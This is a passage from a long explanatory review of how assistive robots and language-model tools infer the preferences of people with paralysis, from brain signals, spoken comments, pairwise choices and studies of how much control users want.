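where α sets how much the brain signal counts. The new formula deals with one version of Vera's problem. If the decoder is completely unsure and gives 0.5, the brain signal adds nothing, whereas the old formula would have added a reward of 0.5. If the decoder gives 0.1 regardless of what she thinks, though, the robot still receives a small reward for everything it does.

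| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate (± standard deviation) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% ± 38 | 2.54 |
| 0.3 | 37% ± 45 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 14% ± 32 | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the robot became too cautious. It had fewer collisions but completed the task less often than a robot with no brain signal. Kim and colleagues think the larger weight amplified noise in the ErrPs. Their first study got its best results at 0.7, the highest weight they tried, so the right weight seems to depend on the details of the method. Using one weight for everyone could make the robot worse for people with noisy signals while improving it for others.

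The review by Achanccaray and colleagues covers several robots that learned from live ErrPs, including one that learned which action a person wanted when they made a particular gesture. How well this robot learned correlated strongly with how accurately the system detected ErrPs, with coefficients of about 0.87 to 0.97. Similarly, among the people who corrected the wine-glass robot, the robot learned less from those whose signals were harder to read.

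The review includes 13 papers on ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, all based on laboratory work. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. In most of the experiments, the researchers deliberately made the robot make errors, typically in 20% to 35% of trials, which is a higher rate than people would accept at home. As the calculation above shows, if the robot made fewer errors, a larger share of the same decoders' detections would be false alarms.

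### Using brain signals as commands

Most brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis decode commands for a device, such as a movement the user attempts or imagines, rather than the user's judgment of what the device does. These commands are deliberate, so the decoder doesn't have to distinguish surprise from dislike, but commands decoded from EEG are often too imprecise to steer a robot arm well.

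One solution is to have an AI system infer the user's goal and help them reach it. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested two such systems with able-bodied people and one person with paralysis, all using EEG. The first copilot helped move a cursor to a target, and the person with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate they managed alone. The second helped control a robot arm that moved blocks to different places on a table, a task the person with paralysis could not do without the copilot.

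These gains are much larger than any ErrP study has shown for a disabled user, but they come from one person. They also depend on the system inferring the goal correctly, which is easier when only a few targets are visible. As with the sip-and-puff system that was given the best path, success on assigned targets doesn't show how often the copilot would override someone who wanted something else.

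The copilot could use ErrPs to check its guesses. *towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* presents a first system that both decodes the movement a person is attempting and looks for ErrPs while the robot responds. Twelve able-bodied people and one person with a spinal cord injury tested it, and their ErrPs resembled those in earlier studies.

A copilot's wrong guess is a good target for ErrP detection because it happens at a fairly clear moment, when the arm turns towards the wrong block. With so many false alarms, the robot shouldn't treat a detected ErrP as proof that the user has rejected its choice. It could pause and highlight the next most likely block, then carry on with the first if the user doesn't switch. A false alarm would then delay the arm by a few seconds, while a correct detection would give the user a chance to change the goal before the arm picked anything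 up.

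## Pairwise choices against spoken comments in a study of ten people with paralysis

A remark such as "too close" can show what a robot did wrong, which an ErrP can't. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested whether people with paralysis could personalise a robot by commenting on what it did. They recruited ten adults, aged 45 on average, who had paralysis in their arms and legs from conditions such as spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). On a standard measure of independence, participants averaged 48.1 out of 91 for physical tasks and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and thinking.

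Participants watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen and placing them near the user. The researchers wanted to learn how fast each person would like the robot to move, how much distance it should keep and how often it should announce what it was doing. An operator secretly controlled the robot's arm so that it performed consistently.

### Three ways to ask

Each participant gave feedback in three ways, in an order that varied between people.

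| | Questionnaire | Pairwise comparisons | Free comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour | Spoke or typed about each phase of the task |
| Average time | 4 min 10 s | 30 min (time limit) | 6 min 16 s |
| Amount of feedback | Complete | About 41 of 153 comparisons | 4 to 226 words, 73 on average |

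The comparisons took about 44 seconds each, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The researchers set the time limit to prevent extreme fatigue. In a home, the questions would stop when the person got too tired, and the robot would have to rely on its prior for anything it hadn't yet asked about.

Participants rated the comments as less burdensome than the comparisons on every part of a workload questionnaire. The abstract calls the reduction significant, but the paper gives no p-values for it.

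The results for comments and the questionnaire were much closer. Comments took two minutes longer, but participants found them less mentally and physically demanding and felt they had performed better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments, which the researchers attribute to one participant who was severely tired and gave comments straight after the comparisons. Without that participant, both averages were lower for comments than for the questionnaire.

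That explanation is plausible, but if removing one person reverses a result, the result is weak evidence either way. The outlier is also informative, because a robot that asks too many questions in the morning may get worse feedback for the rest of the day.

Shankar and colleagues prefer comments to questionnaires partly because someone has to write new questions for every new situation or robot ability. Their system needs some of the same work, since a designer has to list the settings and the values each can take.

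### From a remark to a rule

One of the paper's sample remarks is "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe." Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash receives remarks like this along with the person's medical background, a description of the task and the list of settings. It turns the remarks into rules in three steps.

1. **Sorting.** The model classifies the remark using the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe a client's abilities, habits and surroundings. This remark goes under the client's values and beliefs.
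2. **Inferring rules.** For each setting, the model writes a default, any exceptions and a reason for them. A sample rule in the paper keeps the robot at a medium distance by default and at a high distance when it approaches the user's side. The reason given is that the user, who has had a stroke, dislikes having the robot in their personal space.
3. **Building a decision tree.** The model converts the rule into yes/no questions that an ordinary control program can follow. Here there is one question, whether the robot is approaching the user's side. If so, the distance is high, and otherwise it is medium.

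(The paper presents the remark and the rule as separate examples, but they fit together closely.)

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the system runs the whole process ten times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then scores the structure of every tree. It checks that each question tests a single observable condition, that the yes and no branches are distinct and that every path ends in a permitted setting. The system keeps the set of trees with the highest score. If none of the ten sets is perfect, it stops and flags them for human review.

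The sorting step is meant to uncover why someone reacted as they did. If a person complains that the robot scared them by moving too fast, taking the complaint literally would mean slowing the robot down, although the person might only have wanted a warning. The study didn't compare the system with a version that skipped this step, so it is unclear how much the clinical framework helps.

The example also shows that a remark can change meaning when the interpreter turns it into a rule. The person objected to having the robot on their left, and the rule makes it keep further away. They may have wanted it on their right, close enough to reach, but the robot has no setting for that. A person speaking freely has an almost unlimited choice set, while the interpreter can choose only among speeds, distances and numbers of notifications.

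### Checks by therapists and users

Two experts checked all 42 inferred rules against the decision trees and found that every one had carried over correctly. The researchers also planted faults in 360 sets of trees, and the second model scored them with 96.94% accuracy. But it was instructed to ignore clinical logic, so a well-formed rule based on a misreading of the person would still pass.

Three occupational therapists checked the interpretation. The paper reports 93.3% agreement on the quality of the reasoning, with scores of 4 or 5 out of 5. The therapists also reviewed the final rules, with 90.0% consensus that the rules were safe and matched what people had asked for.

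Participants then reviewed the rules made from their own comments. The paper reports 86.7% consensus that the settings were appropriate. It also reports that participants understood the planned behaviour and were willing to use the robot. With ten participants, 86.7% can't be the share who were satisfied, so it is best read as a rough sign of approval.

Approval is also a lenient test, because someone may accept any sensible set of rules. A stricter test would be to show each participant their own rules and another participant's, without labels, and ask which they preferred. If participants didn't tend to prefer their own, the system would have learned what suits most users but little about each one.

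The researchers also did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the other two methods would have produced. They explain that the comparisons were incomplete and that the questionnaire gave narrower, situation-specific settings. They don't claim that comments lead to better behaviour. The study shows that comments are an easy way to give feedback, but not whether they are the most accurate way.

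Participants judged the rules without seeing a physical robot follow them. All could speak or type and had the cognitive and communication skills to evaluate the videos. The system worked despite small speech-recognition errors for people with mildly slurred speech, but the researchers expect that worse recognition would introduce errors directly into the rules.

### Would better-chosen questions have closed the gap?

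The comparison method needed so many questions because it treated each pair separately. If someone preferred A to B and B to C, the robot would still have to ask about A and C. Shankar and colleagues chose this method because real preferences can be inconsistent. Their example is a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them.

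That person's preferences are actually consistent. Suppose speed is worth 1 point, silence is worth 2, and the combination costs 4:

- slow and silent: 2
- fast and talkative: 1
- slow and talkative: 0
- fast and silent: −1

A reward function with one extra weight for the combination can represent this ranking, so the robot could use each answer to predict others.

The robot could also choose its questions. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the possibilities. They add that actively choosing questions can greatly improve learning when there is time for only a few. One approach picks the question that should reduce the robot's uncertainty most while still being easy to answer.

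Eighteen options form 153 pairs, but a knockout tournament finds the favourite in 17 comparisons if preferences are consistent and the person makes no mistakes. At 44 seconds each, those comparisons take about 12 minutes. If every answer could rule out half of the remaining options, five comparisons would be enough, taking less than four minutes. At that rate, learning a separate favourite for each of seven situations would take 35 comparisons and about 26 minutes, unless answers about one situation helped to predict the others. Noisy answers would increase all these comparison counts and times.

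Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen questions would require too much interaction, but they didn't test this. Choosing questions actively would probably have removed most of the gap for a single set of preferences. Comments would still have an advantage when people want exceptions, because someone can say that the robot should slow down near hot food even if the designer never thought to ask.

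More expressive answers could narrow the gap further. Wilde and colleagues let people show on a slider how strongly they preferred one option, and this improved learning in their experiments. A slider would be awkward for Marek, but he could sip for the first option or puff for the second, hard if his preference was strong and softly if it was weak. If he puffed too hard, the robot would overestimate the strength of his preference but still identify the option he preferred.

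### When the interpreter fills a gap

The system has to choose a default for every setting, even when the person says very little. Suppose Helen, who has a spinal cord injury, watches the robot and says only "It's a bit slow." She hasn't mentioned distance, so the language model has to infer her preferred distance from something other than her remark.

It might use Helen's diagnosis. Shankar and colleagues suggest that someone with a spinal cord injury may need the robot to keep further away to protect their wheelchair. If 70% of people with Helen's injury want that, a large distance is a reasonable first guess, but it is wrong for the other 30%. Helen is one of them because she can't reach far.

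A guess based on similar people is often better than none, but the decision tree doesn't record it as a guess. It stores "high", just as it would if Helen had asked for more distance. A Bayesian robot would instead store a 70% probability that she wants more distance, and could calculate that a question was worthwhile. If she then picked the closer option in a single comparison, with a β of 2 and a 1-unit preference, the probability that she wants the robot close would rise from 30% to 76%.

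The system does have some safeguards. Its instructions forbid the language model to invent diagnoses, and Helen can check the written reasons for wrong assumptions. Unless the user asks, the system also doesn't create rules that change over time.

But the reviewing therapists wanted it to anticipate more. They listed as one weakness that it didn't adjust settings in advance based on a diagnosis alone. Adjusting them this way may be good clinical practice when a mistake could injure someone. For a matter of taste, it would replace Helen's preference with a typical patient's, and reviewers who share the same idea of a typical patient might not notice.

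Differences between the ten runs could help reveal guesses. If six runs gave Helen a high distance and four a medium one, her comment probably didn't make clear which she wanted, and the robot could ask her. The current system discards this information because it selects a set of trees by structure. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that a rule was right, though, since all ten come from the same model and could share a stereotype.

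### Comments at a few words a minute

Free comments were quick in this study largely because people could speak. The average comment was 73 words, which takes about half a minute to say at 150 words a minute. Someone who types with their eyes at 8 words a minute would need nine minutes for it, and someone who types at 2 words a minute would need longer than the 30 minutes the comparisons took.

Language models can reduce how much people have to type. In *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users with Severe Motor Impairments*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023) tested a keyboard on which people type the first letter of each word and choose from five possible sentences. If none is right, they can spell out some of the words or replace a wrong one, so they can still write anything they want.

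Two men with ALS who communicated by eye gaze tried it. One wrote scripted sentences at 6.5 words a minute instead of 4.1. His gain in unscripted conversation was similar in size but not statistically significant. The other reached 10.4 words a minute, compared with 8.1 in his everyday typing.

Checking the suggestions took time. The first man needed 13 seconds on average to select a scripted sentence and 21 seconds for an unscripted one, compared with four or five seconds for a keystroke. When he asked the system to replace a wrong word, it offered the one he wanted 58% of the time in scripted dialogues but only 21% of the time in unscripted ones, where he was expressing his own thoughts.

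Initials are also ambiguous. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) gives the example of h-w-t-g-o-a-p, which could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception." In simulations without patients, a language model included a sentence with the intended meaning among its five suggestions up to 88% of the time, about twice as often as it did without context. But the researchers gave it the speaker's true emotion and purpose. A real device would have to guess these, perhaps from facial expressions that paralysis has made hard to read.

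Some developers use a person's diagnosis to narrow down what they might want to say. *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji* (Łysoń, 2026) describes ChatBCI-Assist, a brain-controlled typing system from Rutgers University. Its developers adapted a language model to messages about the needs of people with ALS. This should make common requests faster to type, but the suggestions could be less relevant for someone who wants to tell a joke or argue about politics.

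### Accepting a sentence that is close enough

A wrong suggestion does little harm if the person rejects it, but rejecting it takes effort. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) asked five users of communication aids to make jokes during a conversation with help from a language model. In a version that let them steer the model with keywords, three participants tended to choose one keyword and take the first suggestion. One used a joystick as a mouse, another used eye gaze, and the third relied on a researcher to enter her choices. A fourth mostly read the suggestions for inspiration and then typed their own jokes.

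A person who types quickly can be selective about accepting suggested text. In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), the lead author, who can't speak but types about 31 words a minute, trained a language model on seven months of his own messages. Over the next three months he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. Even so, he once accepted a phrase he hadn't intended to include, an accurate one about a research method, and he noticed the model steering conversations towards familiar topics.

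Personal data didn't fully solve the problem of a misleading prior either. He avoided swearing and dark jokes while the app was recording him, and he later removed other messages he didn't want the model to imitate, so the model learned from a more polite version of him.

When someone accepts a suggestion, it is hard to tell whether it was what they wanted. In *SocializeChat* (2025), 16 older people with speech impairments tried a tool that suggested replies based on their personal records. Eleven said the suggestions perfectly or mostly matched what they wanted to say, and participants chose without much hesitation. The suggestions may have been right, or just not wrong enough to be worth changing. For *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues interviewed 12 users of communication aids, who expected such suggestions to save time and effort but wanted them to reflect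 their own style.

Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) suggest in *It's Complicated* that people may accept longer predictions more often as they tire, and that a device could respond by offering more of them. This would save effort but give the model the most influence when the user is least able to correct it. Fatigue would then cause systematic error, because tired people's messages would all shift towards the model's predictions.

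Suppose Daniel types with his eyes and wants the robot to slow down, but only while he is eating. His device suggests "Please slow down." Adding "while I'm eating" would take him more than 20 seconds, so he accepts the shorter sentence, and the robot moves slowly all day.

The robot could avoid this by considering how he wrote the message. Suppose it starts with even odds between "always" and "only at meals", and anyone who means "always" will send the short sentence. If people who mean "only at meals" leave out the exception 5% of the time when typing everything themselves, a typed short sentence makes it 95% likely that Daniel means "always". If they accept the short suggestion 40% of the time, accepting it makes "always" only 71% likely. The robot could then ask "Always, or only at meals?", which he could answer with one selection.

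By the same logic, rejecting a suggestion is informative. If Daniel ignores "Please slow down" and spends 40 seconds typing something more specific, the robot should give his exact words a lot of weight. Frisch and colleagues recommend recording when people accept a prediction that is only roughly what they meant, and asking them to review their logs later. Designers could then estimate figures like the 40% in the example.

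A faster channel would leave fewer gaps to fill. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the man with the speech implant described earlier has used it independently for two years. At his average of 56 words a minute, a 73-word comment would take 78 seconds.

### When another person answers

A carer can also act as an interpreter, either by passing on someone's choices or by answering for them. Even a carer who passes on choices accurately can leave the robot with less feedback. The woman in the joke study who directed a researcher made her own selections, but she used the joke feature only once in a version of the tool that required several steps. Weinberg and colleagues suspect that going through another person made the extra steps too much trouble.

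A carer who answers from their own knowledge may know the person's routines well but worry more about collisions than the person does, and so choose a slower robot and a wider distance every time. Because this error is systematic, asking the carer more questions would make the robot's estimate more certain but no more accurate. Frisch and colleagues note that some users of communication aids would like familiar partners to offer suggestions, as long as the users make the final decision. A carer could similarly propose a setting for the robot, which the person could accept or reject with a single switch press.

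Facilitated communication shows how badly collecting feedback can go wrong when nobody can tell who is answering. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a defence of the method, describes a facilitator supporting a disabled person's hand, arm or shoulder, or sometimes just sitting nearby, while the person points at letters or pictures. In most controlled tests, researchers could not confirm that the disabled person wrote the messages. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) acknowledge this in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, but use movement sensors in a single case to argue that the person contributed.

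*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports stylistic traces of both the user and the facilitator in facilitated writing. But the analysis can't establish whose ideas the text contains, so a robot learning from that text might learn the facilitator's preferences instead of the user's. Much stronger evidence would come from a test in which only the user knows the answer, such as asking them to name a picture that the facilitator couldn't see.

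Researchers could test a language model in a similar way. They could ask participants to express an assigned preference that is unusual for their diagnosis, such as a fast robot that comes close and rarely announces itself, and check whether the resulting rules match that preference. They could also give the model the same remark twice with different diagnoses. If "It's a bit slow" produces a wider distance for someone with a spinal cord injury than for someone who has had a stroke, the difference must come from the model's assumptions.

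## How much control disabled people want over an assistive robot

Someone who struggles to steer a robot may not want it to take over. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found measurements a robot can make during a task that correlate with how difficult people find it, and suggested that a robot could use them to decide whether someone needs help. Even if the robot estimates the difficulty correctly, it may be wrong about what the person wants. Correcting an accidental puff into a sip-and-puff controller helps them do what they intended, but taking over means they no longer do the task themselves.

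### Customising the controls of a kitchen robot

Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, studied how people like to control a one-armed wheeled robot over the internet. They ran the study first with 13 people without motor impairments, then with ten with motor impairments, eight of whom had spinal cord injuries. Participants drove the robot to a fridge, picked up a cube from a table, and moved a piece of rubbish from a stove to a recycling bin.

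The interface offered three ways to move the robot:

- **Steps:** each click moves the robot for two seconds.
- **Hold to move:** the robot moves for as long as the user holds the button down.
- **Click to start and stop:** one click starts the movement and another ends it.

People could drive the robot with buttons laid over the camera picture or by drawing a path on it. They tried the options, then did each task once with the default settings and once with their own, in varying order. The researchers reported times and clicks as trends rather than averages.

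| | Without motor impairments | With motor impairments |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular way to move the robot | Hold to move | Hold to move |
| Chose to drive by drawing a path | 54% | 56% |
| Chose steps | Some | None |
| Driving to the fridge | Most were faster and used fewer clicks with their own settings | Most were faster with their own settings, and nearly all used fewer clicks |
| Picking up the cube | Most were faster with the default (steps) | Most were faster on their second attempt, whatever the settings |
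| Average errors with the cube, default settings | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Average errors with the cube, own settings | 1.0 | 0.2 |

People with and without motor impairments largely agreed about the main control setting, which counts against the claim that disabled people always have different preferences. Ranganeni and colleagues still conclude that the groups differed, partly because people with motor impairments avoided controlling the robot in steps, as repeated clicking was tiring, while some people without impairments chose steps for fear of damaging the robot.

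One man used a head array that couldn't hold a button down. If a robot inferred from his settings that he disliked holding a button to move it, it would make the choice-set error described earlier, since he never had that option.

The first group was faster and made fewer errors when picking things up with steps, so a designer who had tested only that group might have kept steps as the default for this task. The second group made fewer errors with their own settings. The averages are small and results varied a lot between people, so they are only weak evidence of a real difference.

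### Why people kept the joystick

Ranganeni and colleagues asked people how they wanted to steer but didn't ask whether they wanted to. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) points out that most research on preferences in this field looks at which type of shared control people prefer rather than how much help they want.

In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked directly about the choice between steering and automation. They recruited ten people at a sports event for veterans who use wheelchairs. Participants twice used a robot arm to pour popcorn kernels into a jug and put the lid on. The first time, they steered the arm roughly into place with a joystick and touched a screen to have it do the precise work. The second time, they did everything with the joystick.

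| | With automation | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 328 seconds | 940 seconds |
| Average mode switches | 17 | 165 |
| Placed the lid at the first attempt | 90% | 30% |

The joystick was also significantly more mentally demanding, and one participant was too exhausted to finish with it. Yet seven of the ten preferred it, and none preferred the touchscreen automation. The other three preferred a third version, in which they steered but could ask for help at any time, with a researcher playing the part of the software.

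People said the joystick gave them independence and a sense of achievement. One explained that although the robot's hand did the work, "my hand is on the joystick". The order of the tests may have favoured the joystick, since everyone had already practised the task with automation.

In the third version, difficulty also poorly predicted when people wanted help. With the joystick alone, people succeeded at the first attempt 80% to 90% of the time on the four steps before the lid, but only 30% of the time when grasping or placing the lid. Yet a robot that offered help only with the lid would have missed seven of the ten requests, of which three concerned pouring, two grasping the cup and two dispensing the kernels. These numbers are small, though, and people had practised by then.

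A longer study also found that better performance did not come with greater satisfaction. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, randomly divided ten people with spinal cord injuries into two groups. For three weeks, one group steered a robot arm manually to fetch objects from shelves, while the other clicked on an object and let the arm fetch it. The automatic group was faster and needed fewer commands. On a questionnaire about the device's effect on their lives, scored from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00.

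This is weak evidence that people prefer manual control. The difference is small, the researchers report no significance test for it, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each person also used only one mode, so no participant compared the two. The study shows that performance can improve a lot without satisfaction improving as much.

Few people seem to want to steer an assistive robot entirely without help. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, tested a robot arm with 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair. The arm suggested directions of movement, and the user controlled it along them. Asked to choose a level of automation from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), participants most often chose 5. Nobody chose the highest levels, but participants generally agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. They may have chosen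 5 partly because they had just used a half-automated system, or because people tend to choose the middle of a scale when unsure.

### What a robot that values speed would infer

Suppose Rosa makes popcorn with a robot arm and her results match the averages in the veterans' study. The designer's reward function subtracts one point per minute and one point per 20 mode switches.

- With the joystick, she loses 15.7 points for time and 8.2 for mode switches, or 23.9 in total.
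- With automation, she loses 5.5 points for time and 0.9 for mode switches, or 6.3 in total (after rounding).

The robot calculates that automation is better for Rosa by 17.6 points. Changing the size of the penalties wouldn't reverse this, because automation is better on both measures.

Rosa nevertheless chooses the joystick every time. If the robot fits a rationality coefficient, β, to her choices, the best non-negative value is 0, because every choice goes against the reward function it assumes. It therefore treats her completely consistent choices as random and ignores them. If the robot keeps β positive and lets the penalties become bonuses, it will infer that she likes slow tasks or frequent mode switches. It might then waste her time when she does ask it to do something.

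The missing feature is how much Rosa values doing the task herself. If this is worth 20 points to her, she will use the joystick for popcorn because automation saves her only 17.6. She may still want automation when it saves her more. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experienced user of a robot arm who estimated that steering one piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The feeding robot in the study took 1.5 minutes on average. At one point per minute, Rosa would save 43.5 points, so she would let the robot feed her. Both choices follow from the same values, but a robot that learned only whether she "likes automation" could not account for both.

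Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, warn against assuming that users want a robot to optimise whatever researchers measure. They ask researchers to justify measures such as efficiency and to choose them with users.

### Feeding robots in the laboratory and at home

Bhattacharjee and colleagues invited ten people with mobility impairments to try a feeding robot, and eight more watched videos of it. The robot always moved the fork itself. In the version with the least automation, the user decided how the fork should pick up the food, how it should approach their mouth and when. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. The researchers deliberately made the robot err in some trials.

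Ratings did not differ statistically significantly between the levels of automation. People agreed that making all the decisions took more effort than using a fully automatic robot, but said they would still use a robot that left all the decisions to them. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a preference in either direction.

The six people with the most limited movement gave significantly higher ratings than the other four for control, for effort and on average across the questions about autonomy. This may not mean they wanted more automation, because they also rated the robot as more useful in general and may have been more pleased with any robot that fed them. One said that using the robot, despite its limitations, "Totally beats going hungry". Another wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except its speed.

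A person may want control over one part of a task and automation for another. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested a feeding robot that users could pause, redirect or steer themselves. Five people with motor impairments and a research team member with quadriplegia each ate a meal with it on campus. The team member then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

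At home, the lighting sometimes interfered with the robot's face detection, and he didn't want the robot approaching his eyes by itself, so he steered the fork. This took many commands until he found a starting position from which one button press would bring the fork to his mouth. But when the researchers showed him how the robot represented nearby obstacles and discussed letting him adjust this, he told them to "Totally automate that".

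The robot automatically brought at least 80% of bites to the user's mouth in six of the ten meals. In the other four, a preference-learning algorithm that counted how often he took over might have inferred that he disliked automation, when he was responding to a particular fault.

People can differ in how assertive they want a robot to be. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to estimate when someone is ready for a bite. Two people with motor impairments tried it at home and could choose how assertively it approached. One used only the least assertive setting. The other tried three settings and chose the most assertive.

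In an earlier phase of the same project, people opened their mouths in anticipation as the fork approached, and the robot misread this and stopped. The researchers changed it to finish the movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth.

FEAST, the robot in that study, can also take direct instructions. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) explains that users say or type what they want and a language model changes the robot's behaviour accordingly. FEAST's developers first studied the needs of 21 disabled people, then tested the robot in homes for five days with two community researchers. Because users can say when they want help, the robot doesn't have to infer it from clumsy steering, though the language model can still misinterpret what they say.

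### Preferences can change with practice and reliability

These stated preferences come from short trials of unfamiliar and imperfect robots. Someone who enjoys making popcorn with a joystick the first time might prefer automation by the hundredth. Styler and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier study in which people who owned robot arms liked automation for repetitive or precise tasks.

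Practice can also make steering more attractive. In their journal article on the three-week study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report that the manual group became markedly faster and needed fewer commands, while the automatic group mainly became more consistent. A robot that took over early because someone was slow could deprive them of the practice that would have made them faster.

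Reliability seems to matter too. In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (correlation −0.90). The relationship was weaker in the manual group (−0.30). When the automatic system performed at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied. These figures are rough because the study had only ten people, but they suggest that people tolerate their own mistakes better than a robot's. Participants in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues said they would accept a robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to their mouth about 25% of the time.

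More reliable robots might therefore persuade some people to give up control. But in the popcorn study, the automation was already more reliable than the participants' own steering, so those who kept the joystick valued something besides fewer errors.

*User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, a study of people with ALS, found that participants mainly hoped to do things for themselves, such as scratching an itch or putting on glasses. Most (71%) used the arm several times a day. However, people don't always need to steer a robot to feel that they are doing something for themselves. In the campus feeding study, participants generally felt more independent with the robot than with a carer, even though the robot did most of the moving.

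One way to handle changing preferences is to let people set how much help they get and adjust it later. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, including four with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them, and all of them settled on an arrangement. With this method, the designer doesn't need to know whether a person is trying to save time, reduce effort or stay in charge.

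The setting should also be easy to change from day to day. Several people in the popcorn study liked automation as a backup, for instance when they were ill or got stuck. If someone uses automation heavily during a bad week, the robot shouldn't infer that they will want it when they recover.

### Who takes part in the studies

Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak reviewed 87 papers on robots that physically assist disabled people. Half included no disabled participants. Nearly all the studies done to guide a robot's design included disabled people, but most evaluations of the resulting systems involved only people without disabilities. Some researchers used blindfolds or braces to simulate an impairment.

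People without disabilities can help test whether a robot works, and their preferences sometimes match those of disabled users, as they largely did for the kitchen robot. But the reviewers warn that there isn't yet enough evidence to generalise from one group to the other. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that measures of how people operated a robot arm, and of how difficult they found it, differed between people with and without spinal cord injuries. A robot that learned to recognise difficulty from uninjured people could therefore misjudge it in someone with an injury.

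Testing a robot with both able-bodied and disabled people can show where the two groups differ. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) tested a feeding robot with nine able-bodied people, then with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves, and concluded that the robot was safe, convenient and easy to use.

Disabled participants don't always represent the likely users either. The veterans in the popcorn study had a median score of 83 out of 128 on a questionnaire about arm and hand function, while the median for people who already own robot arms is 5. The researchers also describe visitors to the sports event as competitive and outgoing, which may help explain why the joystick was popular. One participant thought a friend with a more severe injury might benefit more from automation.

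Entry requirements can narrow a sample further. Styler and colleagues excluded people whose voice impairments made conversation difficult, and Shankar and colleagues required a high-school diploma or equivalent for their study of comments and comparisons. These rules make interviews and questionnaires easier to run, but they leave out people who may find it hardest to tell a robot that it has misunderstood them.

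## Answers from people with limited literacy

Someone who reads with difficulty can usually still press a button or speak, but has trouble with the question itself. They may misread it, guess, agree to be polite or leave it blank. Guessing seems the least harmful of these, because random errors should average out over many answers. But on a form with a limited range of answers, a guess can look like a preference.

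### How guessing can look like a preference

Suppose a robot can take a slow route that stays well clear of Grace or a fast one that passes close to her. Grace fills in a form with ten rows, choosing one of the two routes in each row. The time saved by the fast route rises from 40 seconds in the first row to 130 in the last, in steps of 10. Grace will accept the fast route if it saves at least a minute, so she should pick the slow route in the first two rows and switch to the fast one in row 3. The robot takes a later switch to mean that the person values distance more.

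Grace finds the form hard to follow, and 40% of the time she switches at a random row. A random row is 5.5 on average, so her average switching row is

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 4

Row 4 is a saving of 70 seconds, so the robot thinks she cares more about distance than she does.

A second form covers savings from 25 to 70 seconds, in steps of 5, so one minute is now row 8. If Grace guesses at the same rate, her average answer is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.5, or row 7, which is a saving of 55 seconds. The robot therefore underestimates how much she cares about distance. She looks bold on this form, although she looked cautious on the first with the same preferences.

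Repeating the first form won't correct this. Her guesses are random, but more rows lie above her true switching point than below it, so the guesses raise her average every time.

Using both forms does help. The average saving across all rows is 85 seconds on the first form and 47.5 on the second. If t is the saving Grace really needs and e is the share of the time she guesses, then:

(1 − e)t + 85e = 70

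(1 − e)t + 47.5e = 55

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 37.5e = 15, so e is 0.4 and t is 60 seconds, which is correct. This works only if the robot has enough answers to estimate both averages well.

### The Danish experiments

Several economic experiments had found that people who score lower on cognitive tests choose safer gambles. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these people dislike risk more or just make more mistakes.

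Participants worked down a list of ten choices between two lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. In the first row of the first list, the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns and the riskier one paid 5 or 60. The safer lottery stayed the same down the list, while the top prize of the riskier one rose to 220 crowns. A second list had different prizes, chosen so that people with the same taste for risk would switch later. Participants received real money for one randomly selected row.

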